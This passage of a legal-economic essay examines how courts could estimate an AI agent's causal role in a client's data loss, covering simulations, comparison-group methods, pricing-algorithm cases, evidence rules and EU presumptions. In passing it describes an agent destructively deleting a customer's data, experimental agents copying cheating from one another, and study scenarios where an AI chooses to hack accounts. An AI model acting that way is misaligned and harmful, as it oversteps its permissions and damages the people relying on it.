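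*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes models that would have passed an easy test but failed the relevant one. The researchers gave two existing world models the view from half a second before impact in 100 videos of real collisions, along with the path the camera car had followed. One model generated a collision in only 9 of the 100 cases, and the other in only 12. Often the generated car slowed or stopped, although its given path ran straight into the collision, and in one case a van in its way vanished.

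Both models had been trained on driving records in which almost every dangerous moment ended safely. On ordinary driving they produced realistic video and very few false collisions, so comparing them with ordinary days would not have revealed the problem. The researchers trained a third model on accident videos as well, and it generated a collision in 86 of the 100 cases. Its training videos came from the same collection as the test, which gave it an advantage. It also generated collisions in 8 percent of similar clips where none had happened.

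A company's own records can be lopsided in the same way. If A's staff have caught nearly every bad deletion ticket in time, a model built from those tickets will predict that they would have caught this one too. That prediction favours B, and A's lawyer would be right to object.

Errors also build up over time. If a simulation has a 95 percent chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from a mistake, it has a 60 percent chance of getting all ten steps right in a ten-step run, and only an 8 percent chance of getting all fifty right in a fifty-step run. People add to the problem because they respond to what has changed. Other drivers have hardly reacted one second after a car brakes, but in three days without a deletion, B's staff might have run a sale, fixed a different fault or made a mistake of their own. Short simulations that stop at the first clear consequence are therefore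 easier to defend.

### Simulated people

Even braking, a simple and well-studied human behaviour, is hard to model. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping contains two models meant to show what a "competent and careful" driver could have avoided. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time.

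The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 38 cases, crashing in 3 of them, and did not brake at all in another 4. The second braked earlier than the human in 28 cases and never crashed. So the same driving system could look careful compared with the first model and careless compared with the second. The real drivers had all avoided a crash, so they may have been better or luckier than average, which may make the first model look somewhat worse. But that does not explain why the two models disagree with each other.

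There is no equivalent of the braking formula for the employee with the ticket. An expert could ask a language model to act as the employee, give it the ticket, the same tools and a description of the employee's workload, and count how often it looks inside the volume before deleting it. A thousand runs would produce a precise percentage for the language model, but more runs would not make that percentage a better estimate of what the employee would have done.

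The expert would have to test the simulated employee on real tickets with known outcomes, and keep those outcomes out of its instructions. Suppose the real employee closed 50 deletion tickets last year and looked inside the volume first in 45 of them. A simulation that always looks inside would match 90 percent of the record but would not show when this employee skips that check. The 5 exceptions are more informative, and so are any tickets for volumes that turned out to be in use.

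There may be only two or three of those. B's lawyer might then learn more by questioning the employee under oath, although the employee works for A and has a strong incentive to remember being careful or careless, whichever helps A.

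## Estimating the missing world from comparable cases

The simulation of B's shop assumed that about 100 customers a day would have tried to order if the data had survived. An expert can test that number by looking at similar shops that stayed open on the same days. If those shops had a slow week, B would probably have had one too.

### Four ways to fill in B's missing days

The simplest method is a before-and-after comparison. It produces the 15,000 euros that B claims, but that figure combines the agent's effect with the effects of everything else that changed that week, such as warm weather or the end of a sale.

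A comparison group shows what else changed while B was closed. Suppose similar shops hosted elsewhere received 90 orders a day during that time. The expert could assume that B would have received 90 too, but that only works if these shops normally receive as many orders as B. If they normally received 120 and had fallen to 108, the expert would credit B with 108 orders a day in a week when its own orders would probably have dropped below 100.

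Difference-in-differences avoids this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. If the similar shops fell from 100 orders a day to 90 while B fell from 100 to none, B's loss is

(100 − 0) − (100 − 90) = 90 orders a day.

Over three days that comes to 3 × 90 × 50 = 13,500 euros. If the outage would have closed the shop on day two anyway, only two days count, and the figure is 9,000 euros.

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unaffected cases, which helps when no single shop resembles B. Suppose B sold 110 orders a day in January, 90 in February and 100 in March. Shop X sold 120, 80 and 100, and shop Y sold 100 every month. A mix of half X and half Y matches B's sales in all three months. If X then sold 84 a day and Y sold 92 while B was closed, the mix gives an estimate of 88 orders a day for B, and B's loss over three days is 13,200 euros.

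Each method depends on an assumption about days that nobody observed:

| Method | What has to be true | A check that can expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Nothing else would have changed B's orders | Apply the method to three ordinary days, when it should find no loss |
| Comparison group | B would have sold as much as the other shops | Compare their sales before the deletion |
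| Difference-in-differences | B's orders would have changed as the others' did, known as parallel trends | See whether they moved together in earlier months |
| Synthetic control | A mix that matched B before the deletion would have kept matching it | Choose the weights from older data and see whether the mix predicts B's last weeks before the deletion |

These checks can show that an assumption is wrong but cannot prove it right. Two shops' revenue may rise and fall together for a year and then diverge in the week of the deletion, for instance because one had planned a sale.

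### Choosing the comparison group

The estimate of B's loss can depend more on the choice of comparison group than on the choice of method. In each row below, the comparison shops took 100 orders a day before the deletion.

| Comparison group | Orders a day while B was closed | B's loss over three days | Leaving out day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar shops hosted elsewhere | 90 | 13,500 euros | 9,000 euros |
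| B's closest rivals | 110 | 16,500 euros | 11,000 euros |
| Other shops hosted by A | 60 | 9,000 euros | 6,000 euros |

A good comparison group resembles B but was unaffected by the agent's action, and those two requirements often conflict. B's lawyer might prefer the rivals because they sell the same goods to the same people. But the deletion probably raised the rivals' sales, because some customers who found B closed would have ordered from them instead. A's lawyer might prefer A's other customers because they use the same hosting. But if the agent's clean-up slowed their sites too, their sales understate what B would have sold.

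The shops' size also matters. If the similar shops were ten times as large as B and their orders fell from 1,000 to 900, subtracting that fall of 100 from B's orders would imply that B would have sold nothing anyway. The expert should instead apply the 10 percent fall to B's orders, which again gives 90.

Unlike the simulation, the 9,000 euro estimate doesn't account for customers who came back to order later. If the similar shops were back to 100 orders by day four, B's 35 extra orders that day reduce the loss by 1,750 euros. At the simulation's return rate, 18 of the 90 customers the outage turned away on day two would have ordered on day three without the deletion. Those lost orders add 900 euros, which brings the loss to 8,150 euros.

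Like the simulation, the similar shops cannot show whether the data would have survived the employee's ticket.

### German petrol stations

Economists have used these methods to study pricing algorithms, software that sets or recommends prices. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The economists did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly.

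Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in a summary with the same title. The team tracked how often a station changed its prices and how it reacted to its rivals, the oil price and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four patterns broke within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks were in summer 2017.

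A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, which would bias a comparison with other stations. The team therefore used an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other effect on profits. They chose the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted the software, since headquarters may help pay for new technology. This works only if a brand that promotes the software does not simultaneously change anything else that affects its stations' margins.

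By this method, adoption raised a station's margin by roughly 15 percent. The margin is only part of the pump price, so drivers saw a much smaller percentage increase. According to the published study, only stations with local competitors gained. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov estimate that rise at almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. This pattern suggests that competition weakened, because stations without rivals should also have gained if the software had simply been better at judging demand.

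The estimates changed considerably before publication. Assad's 2020 working paper reported an average increase of 9 percent, and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The later figure of almost 40 percent includes three-station markets, so it is not strictly comparable with the 28 percent. Both versions found an increase, but a court that relied on the early figures might have set damages too low. The team also could not see whether competing stations used the same software, which matters for deciding who is responsible.

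### Rental-pricing software

A bigger dispute concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected adoption dates for pricing software by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media, and combined them with yearly rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software.

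They then compared adopters with non-adopters of similar quality in the same area. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents and filled more apartments. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. A study of only the recession would have reached the opposite conclusion from a study of only the recovery.

Calder-Wang and Kim call parallel trends "inherently untestable", but they found no sign that adopters' rents were already diverging before adoption. The pattern held when they added buildings that had not adopted yet to the control group, and when they compared only buildings that adopted at some point, though it was statistically weaker in later years.

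Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell from difference-in-differences why rents rose in the recovery. Software that reacts quickly to demand raises rents in a boom, and so does software that helps landlords price as a group. To separate these explanations, they modeled renters' choices. In the model, a typical building that raises its rent by 1 percent on its own loses about 3.3 percent of its renters. If all the buildings in their data raised rents by 1 percent together, they would lose only about 1.3 percent, so landlords gain by raising rents together.

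For the years before 2018, a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profits fitted actual rents better than one in which each landlord maximises its own. The estimated cost to renters was about $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they did not observe any act of coordination and cannot say whether anyone broke the law.

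RealPage's purchase of its main rival, LRO, in December 2017 allowed another test. If users of the same software coordinate, rents should have risen most in places where both companies had many customers. Calder-Wang and Kim found no statistically significant effect on rents or occupancy. This could mean nobody was coordinating, but RealPage kept running the two programs separately, so the merger may not have changed what landlords' software did. A court should check that an event changed the conduct in question before it relies on a finding of no effect.

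An earlier estimate by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), was much higher. The housing group NLIHC, in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, reports the estimate as $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023. According to the Council's appendix, the $70 estimate uses figures for renters' sensitivity to price from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. Those figures were 4.8 and 1.9 percent, but the 2026 version revised them to 3.3 and 1.3 percent.

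Doane, Froeb and two colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords have little to gain from coordination. American apartments were 94.3 percent full in February 2026, and a nearly full building cannot take many renters from a rival that raises its rent. They also argue that better forecasts make landlords less inclined to hold apartments empty in the hope of a higher offer, which lowers rents. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

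Doane and colleagues put the software's effect at about 1.5 percent of rent, citing the 2024 draft of the same study. The two sides' estimates are close, since $25 is 1.5 percent of a rent of about $1,670. They disagree more about whether the effect is small enough to ignore, and about what would have happened to rents without the software. RealPage's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's past use of pooled private data had led to lower rents. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are now trying to separate the effect of shared information from that of collusion.

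Courts have not resolved the question either. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to 37 settlements worth $359.9 million, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, by Robins Kaplan, one of the renters' law firms. RealPage and the landlords who settled deny wrongdoing, and the case continues against other defendants.

Courts have ruled differently in lawsuits against a competitor, Yardi. In October 2025, a California court ruled for Yardi and its co-defendants, relying on evidence Yardi produced about its software, Inside Class Actions reported. The parties had agreed to start with how the software used customers' pricing data, so the court did not need an estimate of what rents would otherwise have been. A year later, a federal judge in Washington largely refused to end a separate case against Yardi, according to Riley (2026), in *Landlord Discovery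 Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

### Why AI agents strain these methods

The comparison methods need unaffected parties, which become harder to find as agents spread. Calder-Wang and Kim classed all 20 of the largest American apartment managers as users of pricing software, so they had no large manager without it to compare against. B's claim is easier because the similar shops can use agents too, as long as no agent deleted their data that week. But an expert who wants to know whether agents make data loss more common needs firms without agents, and the few that remain may be unusual in other ways.

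Firms that adopt later can serve as a comparison until they adopt, but using them after that can give badly wrong results. Suppose pricing software raises a building's rent by a total of $10 after one year and $40 after two. This year, a new adopter's rent goes up by $10 and an early adopter's by another $30. An expert who treats the early adopter as unaffected will conclude that the software lowered rents by $20. Calder-Wang and Kim used a newer form of difference-in-differences that avoids such comparisons.

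Agents also affect firms that do not use them. If adopters raise their rents by $25 and neighbouring non-adopters follow with $10, comparing the two groups shows an effect of only $15, although renters in both pay more. Calder-Wang and Kim think their $25 estimate is probably too low, partly because it leaves out any increase by non-adopters. The remedy is to compare whole markets, as the petrol-station team did when it compared towns where every station had adopted with towns where none had. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating from their neighbours, so an expert studying agents that share a workspace should compare whole groups too. Comparing whole markets or groups leaves far fewer cases.

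An agent can also change over time. RealPage introduced a successor to its main program in 2020, just after Calder-Wang and Kim's data end. The renters' settlement covers October 2018 to November 2025, so their data overlap with only about the first 15 months and provide no direct evidence about the newer program. AI developers release new models much more often. If A switched to a new model a week before the deletion, a year of records from the old model would be weak evidence about the new one.

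Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who has access to the software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Prices were higher at first in one of the two versions, but participants increasingly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, and many stopped using it. The researchers found only limited evidence that it helped sellers collude. They note that real firms might adopt such algorithms more readily if they believed the technology raised profits, so the risk of collusion could be higher outside the experiment.

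If a market has fixed rules, an expert can also work without an unaffected comparison group. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines large batteries that sell power in Australia, many of which use automatic bidding software from the same few companies. The researchers change a battery's bids and recalculate the market's prices from public data, much as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission recalculated California's. This shows what different bids would have earned under the same rules, but not which bids the owners would have made without the software.

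B's shop is also only one case, so an expert cannot use it alone to measure how far off the estimate might be. The expert can, however, test the same method on shops that never closed. Suppose the expert takes 19 such shops, pretends that each closed for the same three days, and predicts its orders from those of the others. If most predictions are within 12 orders a day of the true figure, a reasonable range for B's lost orders is 78 to 102 a day, or 11,700 to 15,300 euros over three days.

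The same exercise can test whether anything unusual happened. If B's sales fell further below the prediction than those of all 19 other shops, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. With only four other shops, it would be 1 in 5, however large B's fall was. Nobody doubts that B's sales collapsed, but this limit matters for smaller effects, such as those of an agent that makes a shop's website slightly slower.

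### An average effect and one claimant's loss

Even a perfectly estimated average, like the rates used to calculate the probability of necessity, does not show what happened to one person. An average increase of $25 a month could mean that every renter paid $25 more, or that a quarter of renters paid $100 more and the rest paid nothing extra. In the second case, a renter picked at random was probably not harmed.

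American courts face this problem when many buyers sue together as a class. Jacobson (2026), in *Averaging in Antitrust Class Certification*, gives an example in which two buyers each lose $10 and a third gains $5. The average loss is $5, which is wrong for all three. Jacobson concludes that courts usually accept an average if everyone paid too much, though by different amounts, but not if it hides a significant number of people who lost nothing.

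In a case about canned tuna, an appeals court let buyers rely on a model that assumed a uniform overcharge of 10.28 percent, because a conspiracy could plausibly have raised the starting point for every negotiation. Another appeals court rejected averages in a case about the drug Lamictal, where buyers had negotiated their prices individually and up to a third of them had probably paid no more than they otherwise would have. In November 2025, a New York court refused to certify a class of Keurig coffee buyers for similar reasons.

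Calder-Wang and Kim's results suggest that RealPage's customers could raise the same objection, since adopters charged less than other landlords during the recession. Their data cannot show whether that happened again during the settlement period. Monterose (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*, that renters had asked the Tennessee court to certify a class.

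Scripps News explains in *Overpay on rent?* that the administrators will divide the settlement money, after fees and expenses, based on how much rent each person paid. Nobody therefore has to work out what each renter who is covered would have paid without the software. A renter whose landlord ignored the software's recommendations will receive as much as one who paid the same rent to a landlord who followed every recommendation.

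## How courts test simulations and expert models

B can use an expert's replay or sales model only if the court admits it. In a US federal court, the judge decides this under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 before a jury sees the evidence. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

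The words "more likely than not" entered the rule in 2023. The standard was older, but many courts had left the jury to weigh these requirements, according to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. Suppose B's expert replays A's agent on a newer model than the one that deleted the volume. A judge might once have admitted the replay and left A's lawyer to challenge it in cross-examination. Now the judge must first decide whether the newer model is a reliable substitute.

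At this stage, the judge assesses the method, not the result. A replay may be reliable and still show only a 40 percent chance that a label would have saved the data. B could present that replay to the jury, but would lose without better evidence.

Judges assess reliability using a list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. They ask whether the method is testable and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The list is flexible, so a method can do badly on one factor and still be admissible.

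Replay does well on testability, since an opposing party with the model and the records can repeat it. It does worse on general acceptance, because the methods are new. This weakness could matter more in states such as New York, whose courts still treat general acceptance as the main test for new scientific methods.

The error rate is the hardest factor to establish. A confidence interval covers only chance variation between runs, not mistakes in the set-up. To measure the error rate, the expert has to test the method on incidents where the answer is already known. If it gets 5 out of 50 staged incidents wrong, the measured error rate is 10 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. The staged incidents also have to resemble the real one, since a method can do much worse on unfamiliar failures, as *ReCast*'s specialised system did.

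### Simulation or illustration

Suppose A's lawyer plays a film in which the employee opens the ticket and deletes the volume without looking inside. If the employee has testified that they intended to do this, the film only illustrates the testimony. Under Rule 107, in force since December 2024, the judge can allow such an aid unless the risk of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its usefulness. The film is not evidence, and the jury normally cannot take it into the jury room.

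If a computer model predicted that the employee would have deleted the volume, the film is a simulation offered as proof, and an expert has to defend the model under Rule 702. The two films could look identical, so the judge has to ask where the events in them came from. This is particularly important for AI systems that generate video, like the driving world models that made collisions disappear, because their output can look like a real recording even though the events never happened.

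### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to form an opinion. It is less clear what happens when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. For example, A's technician might give the agent's log to another AI model, ask which step caused the loss, and print the answer. The technician can testify about running the model but not about whether its answer is reliable.

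Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to the output itself. It is not in force as of December 2026. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it yet.

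The first version covered "machine-generated" evidence, but the revised version covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It requires reasonable notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent has access to it. Evidence from an AI model that reads a transcript and names the decisive step would probably be hard to admit under these requirements, because such models have often been wrong.

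Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) describes a similar gap in civil cases, where a party offering an AI-generated damages projection usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic.

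The US Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the first version. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department argued that existing rules already cover the relevant evidence. Others feared that the rule would cover too much. In National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice gives the examples of location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the first version would encourage unreliable evidence. One reason for this concern is that a rule about AI evidence without an expert could look like permission to leave the expert out. The revised draft largely addresses this concern by normally requiring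 an expert.

The definition of AI in proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is still a problem because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people, which could cover an ordinary sales forecast. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the outside specialists who spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

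Rule 707 would change little in a large case, where both sides hire experts anyway. In a claim the size of B's, it could stop A from relying on an unexplained AI report, but it could also stop B, who cannot afford an expert to defend a cheap AI analysis, from using one.

### Measuring only the loss from the wrong

A reliable model can still measure the wrong loss. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of acquiring so many neighbouring cable systems that it could charge higher prices. They offered four explanations of how this had raised prices, but the trial court let them pursue only one as a class, namely that Comcast had discouraged rivals from building second networks in its area. The subscribers' expert had estimated damages of about $876 million by comparing actual prices with what prices would have been without any of the four effects.

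The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the class could not rely on this model. A damages model must measure only the loss caused by the wrong still in the case, although the calculation need not be exact. The decision concerned class actions, but A could make a similar objection to B's expert, because *Daubert* also requires expert evidence to fit the question in dispute.

Suppose A's agent also moved B's shop to a cheaper, slower server that morning, as the contract allowed, and the slower pages cost B 10 orders a day. The outage still closes the shop on day two, and no customers come back later. Over 30 days, B's orders would be as follows:

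| World | Days open | Orders a day | Total orders | B's loss compared with this world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 27 | 90 | 2,430 | – |
| No deletion, but the slower server | 29 | 90 | 2,610 | 9,000 euros |
| No agent at all | 29 | 100 | 2,900 | 23,500 euros |

If only the deletion was wrongful, B's loss is 9,000 euros, because the other 14,500 euros come from a change that A was entitled to make. But if A had no right to run the agent on that system at all, B's loss is the full 23,500 euros.

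This affects how much of the agent's conduct the expert should remove. Removing the whole run prevents A from arguing that the agent would have repeated a failed deletion, but it also removes the lawful move to a slower server. The expert should remove only the attempts to delete the volume, including any repeats, and leave the move in place. If the agent might then have looked for savings elsewhere, a replay can show what it tends to do.

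The rent claims against RealPage could raise the same difficulty. Simply comparing rents charged by landlords with and without the software would include any increase that came from reacting faster to demand, which competition law generally allows.

### Experiments in English courts

English civil courts have no direct equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing. A judge usually sits without a jury, allows only the expert evidence that the case reasonably requires, and decides how much weight to give it. In its July 2026 statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the optimistic view that "expert evidence obtained through experimentation", such as varying the prompts, can sometimes fill gaps in the factual evidence (quoted in Deka Chambers, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026).

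The Taskforce also thinks that AI's opacity creates no special problem of proof. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the draft statement, which described the difficulties as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. Mills & Reeve report that the final version still describes them as no more severe. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so courts may well follow this one too.

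In one respect, an AI agent is easier to investigate than a person. An expert may be able to restore A's agent to its earlier state a thousand times and count how often it deletes the volume, whereas a court has to rely on testimony about what a surgeon would have done if one instruction had been different. The expert can run this test without understanding the model's reasoning, which supports the Taskforce's view of opacity.

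The comparison is less favourable if the developer has retired the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Courts are used to missing documents, but in this situation the expert also lacks the model they need to test. Even a hosted model that is still available may not repeat its original run.

Experiments can also leave the legal question open. More runs would give more precise estimates of the deletion rates with and without a label, but the probability that the label would have prevented the actual deletion could still lie anywhere in a wide range. No prompt would show what A's employee would have done with the ticket.

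The Taskforce is therefore probably right that opacity alone does not require new rules on causation. But the experiments it trusts require good records and a working model, and the claimant may have neither. The Taskforce accepts in its statement that some counterfactuals will remain impossible to prove, and it points to existing exceptions to the but-for test.

### Access to the model

To run a replay, B's expert needs the original inputs, the right model version, and permission to change the inputs and run the model again. The expert usually does not need the developer's source code or the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer can provide this access on its own computers. B should ask for it early, before the developer retires that version.

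In a US federal case, B can ask to inspect and test relevant material that A controls. If the developer is not a party, B needs a subpoena. The judge considers the cost, the amount at stake, each side's resources and who has access to the information. In England, a judge can order a party to write down and share information that the other side cannot reasonably obtain, but the order doesn't give the other side access to a working model.

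A confidentiality order can let B's expert see the agent's instructions and logs while keeping them from B's staff and the public. This addresses many trade secret objections, though a developer may still worry about an expert who also advises its competitors. Excluding such experts is reasonable, as long as the developer cannot choose B's expert. Under the revised Rule 707 note, an opponent's lack of access is relevant to whether AI evidence is reliable, so a party that wants to use its own AI system as evidence would have a reason to open it to testing.

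Even with equal access, the richer side can run more experiments and show the court only the most favorable one. Suppose A's expert tests 20 changes to the agent's instructions that have no real effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to help A. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. US rules usually let a party keep secret the work of an expert who will not testify, so A could test privately and then give the most favorable set-up to a second expert who will testify.

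The expert's prompts may not be available either. Baker Botts reports that only a handful of courts have decided how much of an expert's prompts and other AI-related work can enter the record. A proposal in Ontario would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). In November, the proposal was awaiting approval by the province's attorney general.

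The best protection is for both sides to agree on the tests in advance and to report every result. A neutral expert could then carry them out. US federal judges can appoint their own expert and divide the cost between the parties, but they rarely do. English judges can order the parties to share one expert, which would make sense for a claim of 15,000 euros. The parties should still be able to question the expert's assumptions, because even a neutral expert can choose the wrong baseline.

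### Questions for the expert

Whoever pays the expert, the following questions can expose most of the weaknesses in a replay or simulation.

| Question | What to look for in B's case |
|---|---|
| Which baseline did you use? | A negligence claim needs an agent run by a careful firm. Removing the agent altogether answers a different question |
| Which model version did you run? | The version from the morning of the deletion, with the same settings and tools, or evidence that a substitute makes similar choices |
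| How many runs did you do, and when did you choose that number? | Enough runs to detect the claimed effect, with no stopping as soon as the result looks good |
| What was the placebo? | Unchanged replays, and a neutral label of equal length if the test adds a label naming B |
| What is the error rate? | Results from similar incidents with known answers, as well as the confidence interval |
| Who chose the assumptions? | The source of each assumption about the employee, the outage and returning customers, and how the result changes without it |
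| What did you supply that the log did not contain? | Any invented reply to the agent's question about whether the volume was still in use |
| What else did you try? | Every run and set-up, including those that helped the other side |

If the original model is no longer available, a test on its successor may still be the best evidence available. But the expert should explain how using a different model affects the conclusion, and the court should not assume that more runs make up for testing the wrong model.

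### How jurors may reason about AI

In a US trial, jurors may have to decide from this evidence whether the agent caused the loss. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examined how ordinary people make such judgments. In five online studies, British and American participants read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses. They rated how much each party had caused the outcome, from 0 to 100, and how likely the outcome would have been without that party's contribution.

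In the first study, a user asked an AI system to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself, and more than 50 people read each version.

| Who decided what | AI's causal rating | User's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 |
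| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user as without the AI. Yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. They were therefore judging cause by more than the but-for test, probably also by who had freely chosen to do wrong.

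In a third study, an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed. Participants gave the person a causal rating above 80, compared with 62 for an AI that had obeyed a person. In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, which had either ignored the results of safety tests or failed to run them. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause. With the developer added, the user's ratings fell, especially when the AI had chosen to hack on its own, but the AI's ratings hardly changed.

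The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, participants gave the user a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 from a separate group that read about a single AI system, although the user did the same thing in both stories. The groups were recruited in separate rounds, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough that a lawyer's description of the system matters.

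A's agent chose the deletion itself, so jurors might focus on the agent and pay too little attention to the permissions A gave it and the lack of an approval step. A's lawyer could encourage this by describing the model, the software around it and the cloud provider's tools as separate actors. B's lawyer could reply that A chose to connect them.

The studies are only indirect evidence about verdicts. Participants read a short story with undisputed facts and gave individual ratings, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating. The story also described a crime that looked deliberate, and people may judge an accidental deletion differently. Still, a judge can reduce the risk by asking the jury for a written answer to a narrower question, such as whether B would probably have kept its data if A had required a person to approve deletions.

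## Presumptions when the defendant holds the evidence

When the defendant holds the evidence, a presumption can help the claimant because the court treats one fact as proved once the claimant has proved another. For instance, someone who proves that they posted a correctly addressed letter usually does not have to prove that it arrived.

A presumption is rebuttable if the defendant can answer it with evidence, but legal systems differ on how much evidence that takes. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 301, the defendant only has to produce some evidence against the presumed fact, and the claimant then has to prove that fact in the usual way. Other presumptions, including most of those in German statutes, move the burden of proof itself, so the defendant has to prove the opposite.

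The difference matters most when the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities. In the earlier replay example, the probability that a label naming B would have prevented the deletion was between 14 and 57 percent. Without a presumption, B loses on this point. If a presumption has moved the burden to A, A loses on the same evidence because it cannot show that the probability is below 50 percent. Under Rule 301, A could end the presumption by producing the replay, and B would then lose.

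### The EU's new product liability rules

The most detailed presumptions for AI cases are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive makes manufacturers liable for the damage their defective products cause, even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product and an AI developer as a manufacturer.

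Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

According to the Directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A developer might therefore have to turn an unreadable log into a timeline. But a replay produces new evidence, so Article 9 probably does not entitle a claimant to one.

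Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then adds five presumptions, all of them rebuttable:

| Article 10 | What the claimant has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| (2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The defect |
| (2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
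| (2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The defect |
| (3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| (4) | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Only the last two presumptions can help with the counterfactual. If a developer hides its log, a defect is presumed, but the claimant must still establish the causal link. The malfunction rule doesn't help with causation either, because it applies only after the claimant has proved that the malfunction caused the damage.

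Under Article 10(3), the court relies mainly on similar cases. If agents that delete files without checking typically cause data loss, the claimant does not have to prove the link again in each case. The developer can reply that this case is unusual, for example because someone else was about to delete the same files. The developer therefore bears the burden of dealing with atypical facts, which the claimant bears in an ordinary claim based on group statistics.

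Article 10(4) covers cases too complex for ordinary proof. The recitals mention machine learning and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult but need not prove that it is, and the developer can dispute the claimed difficulty.

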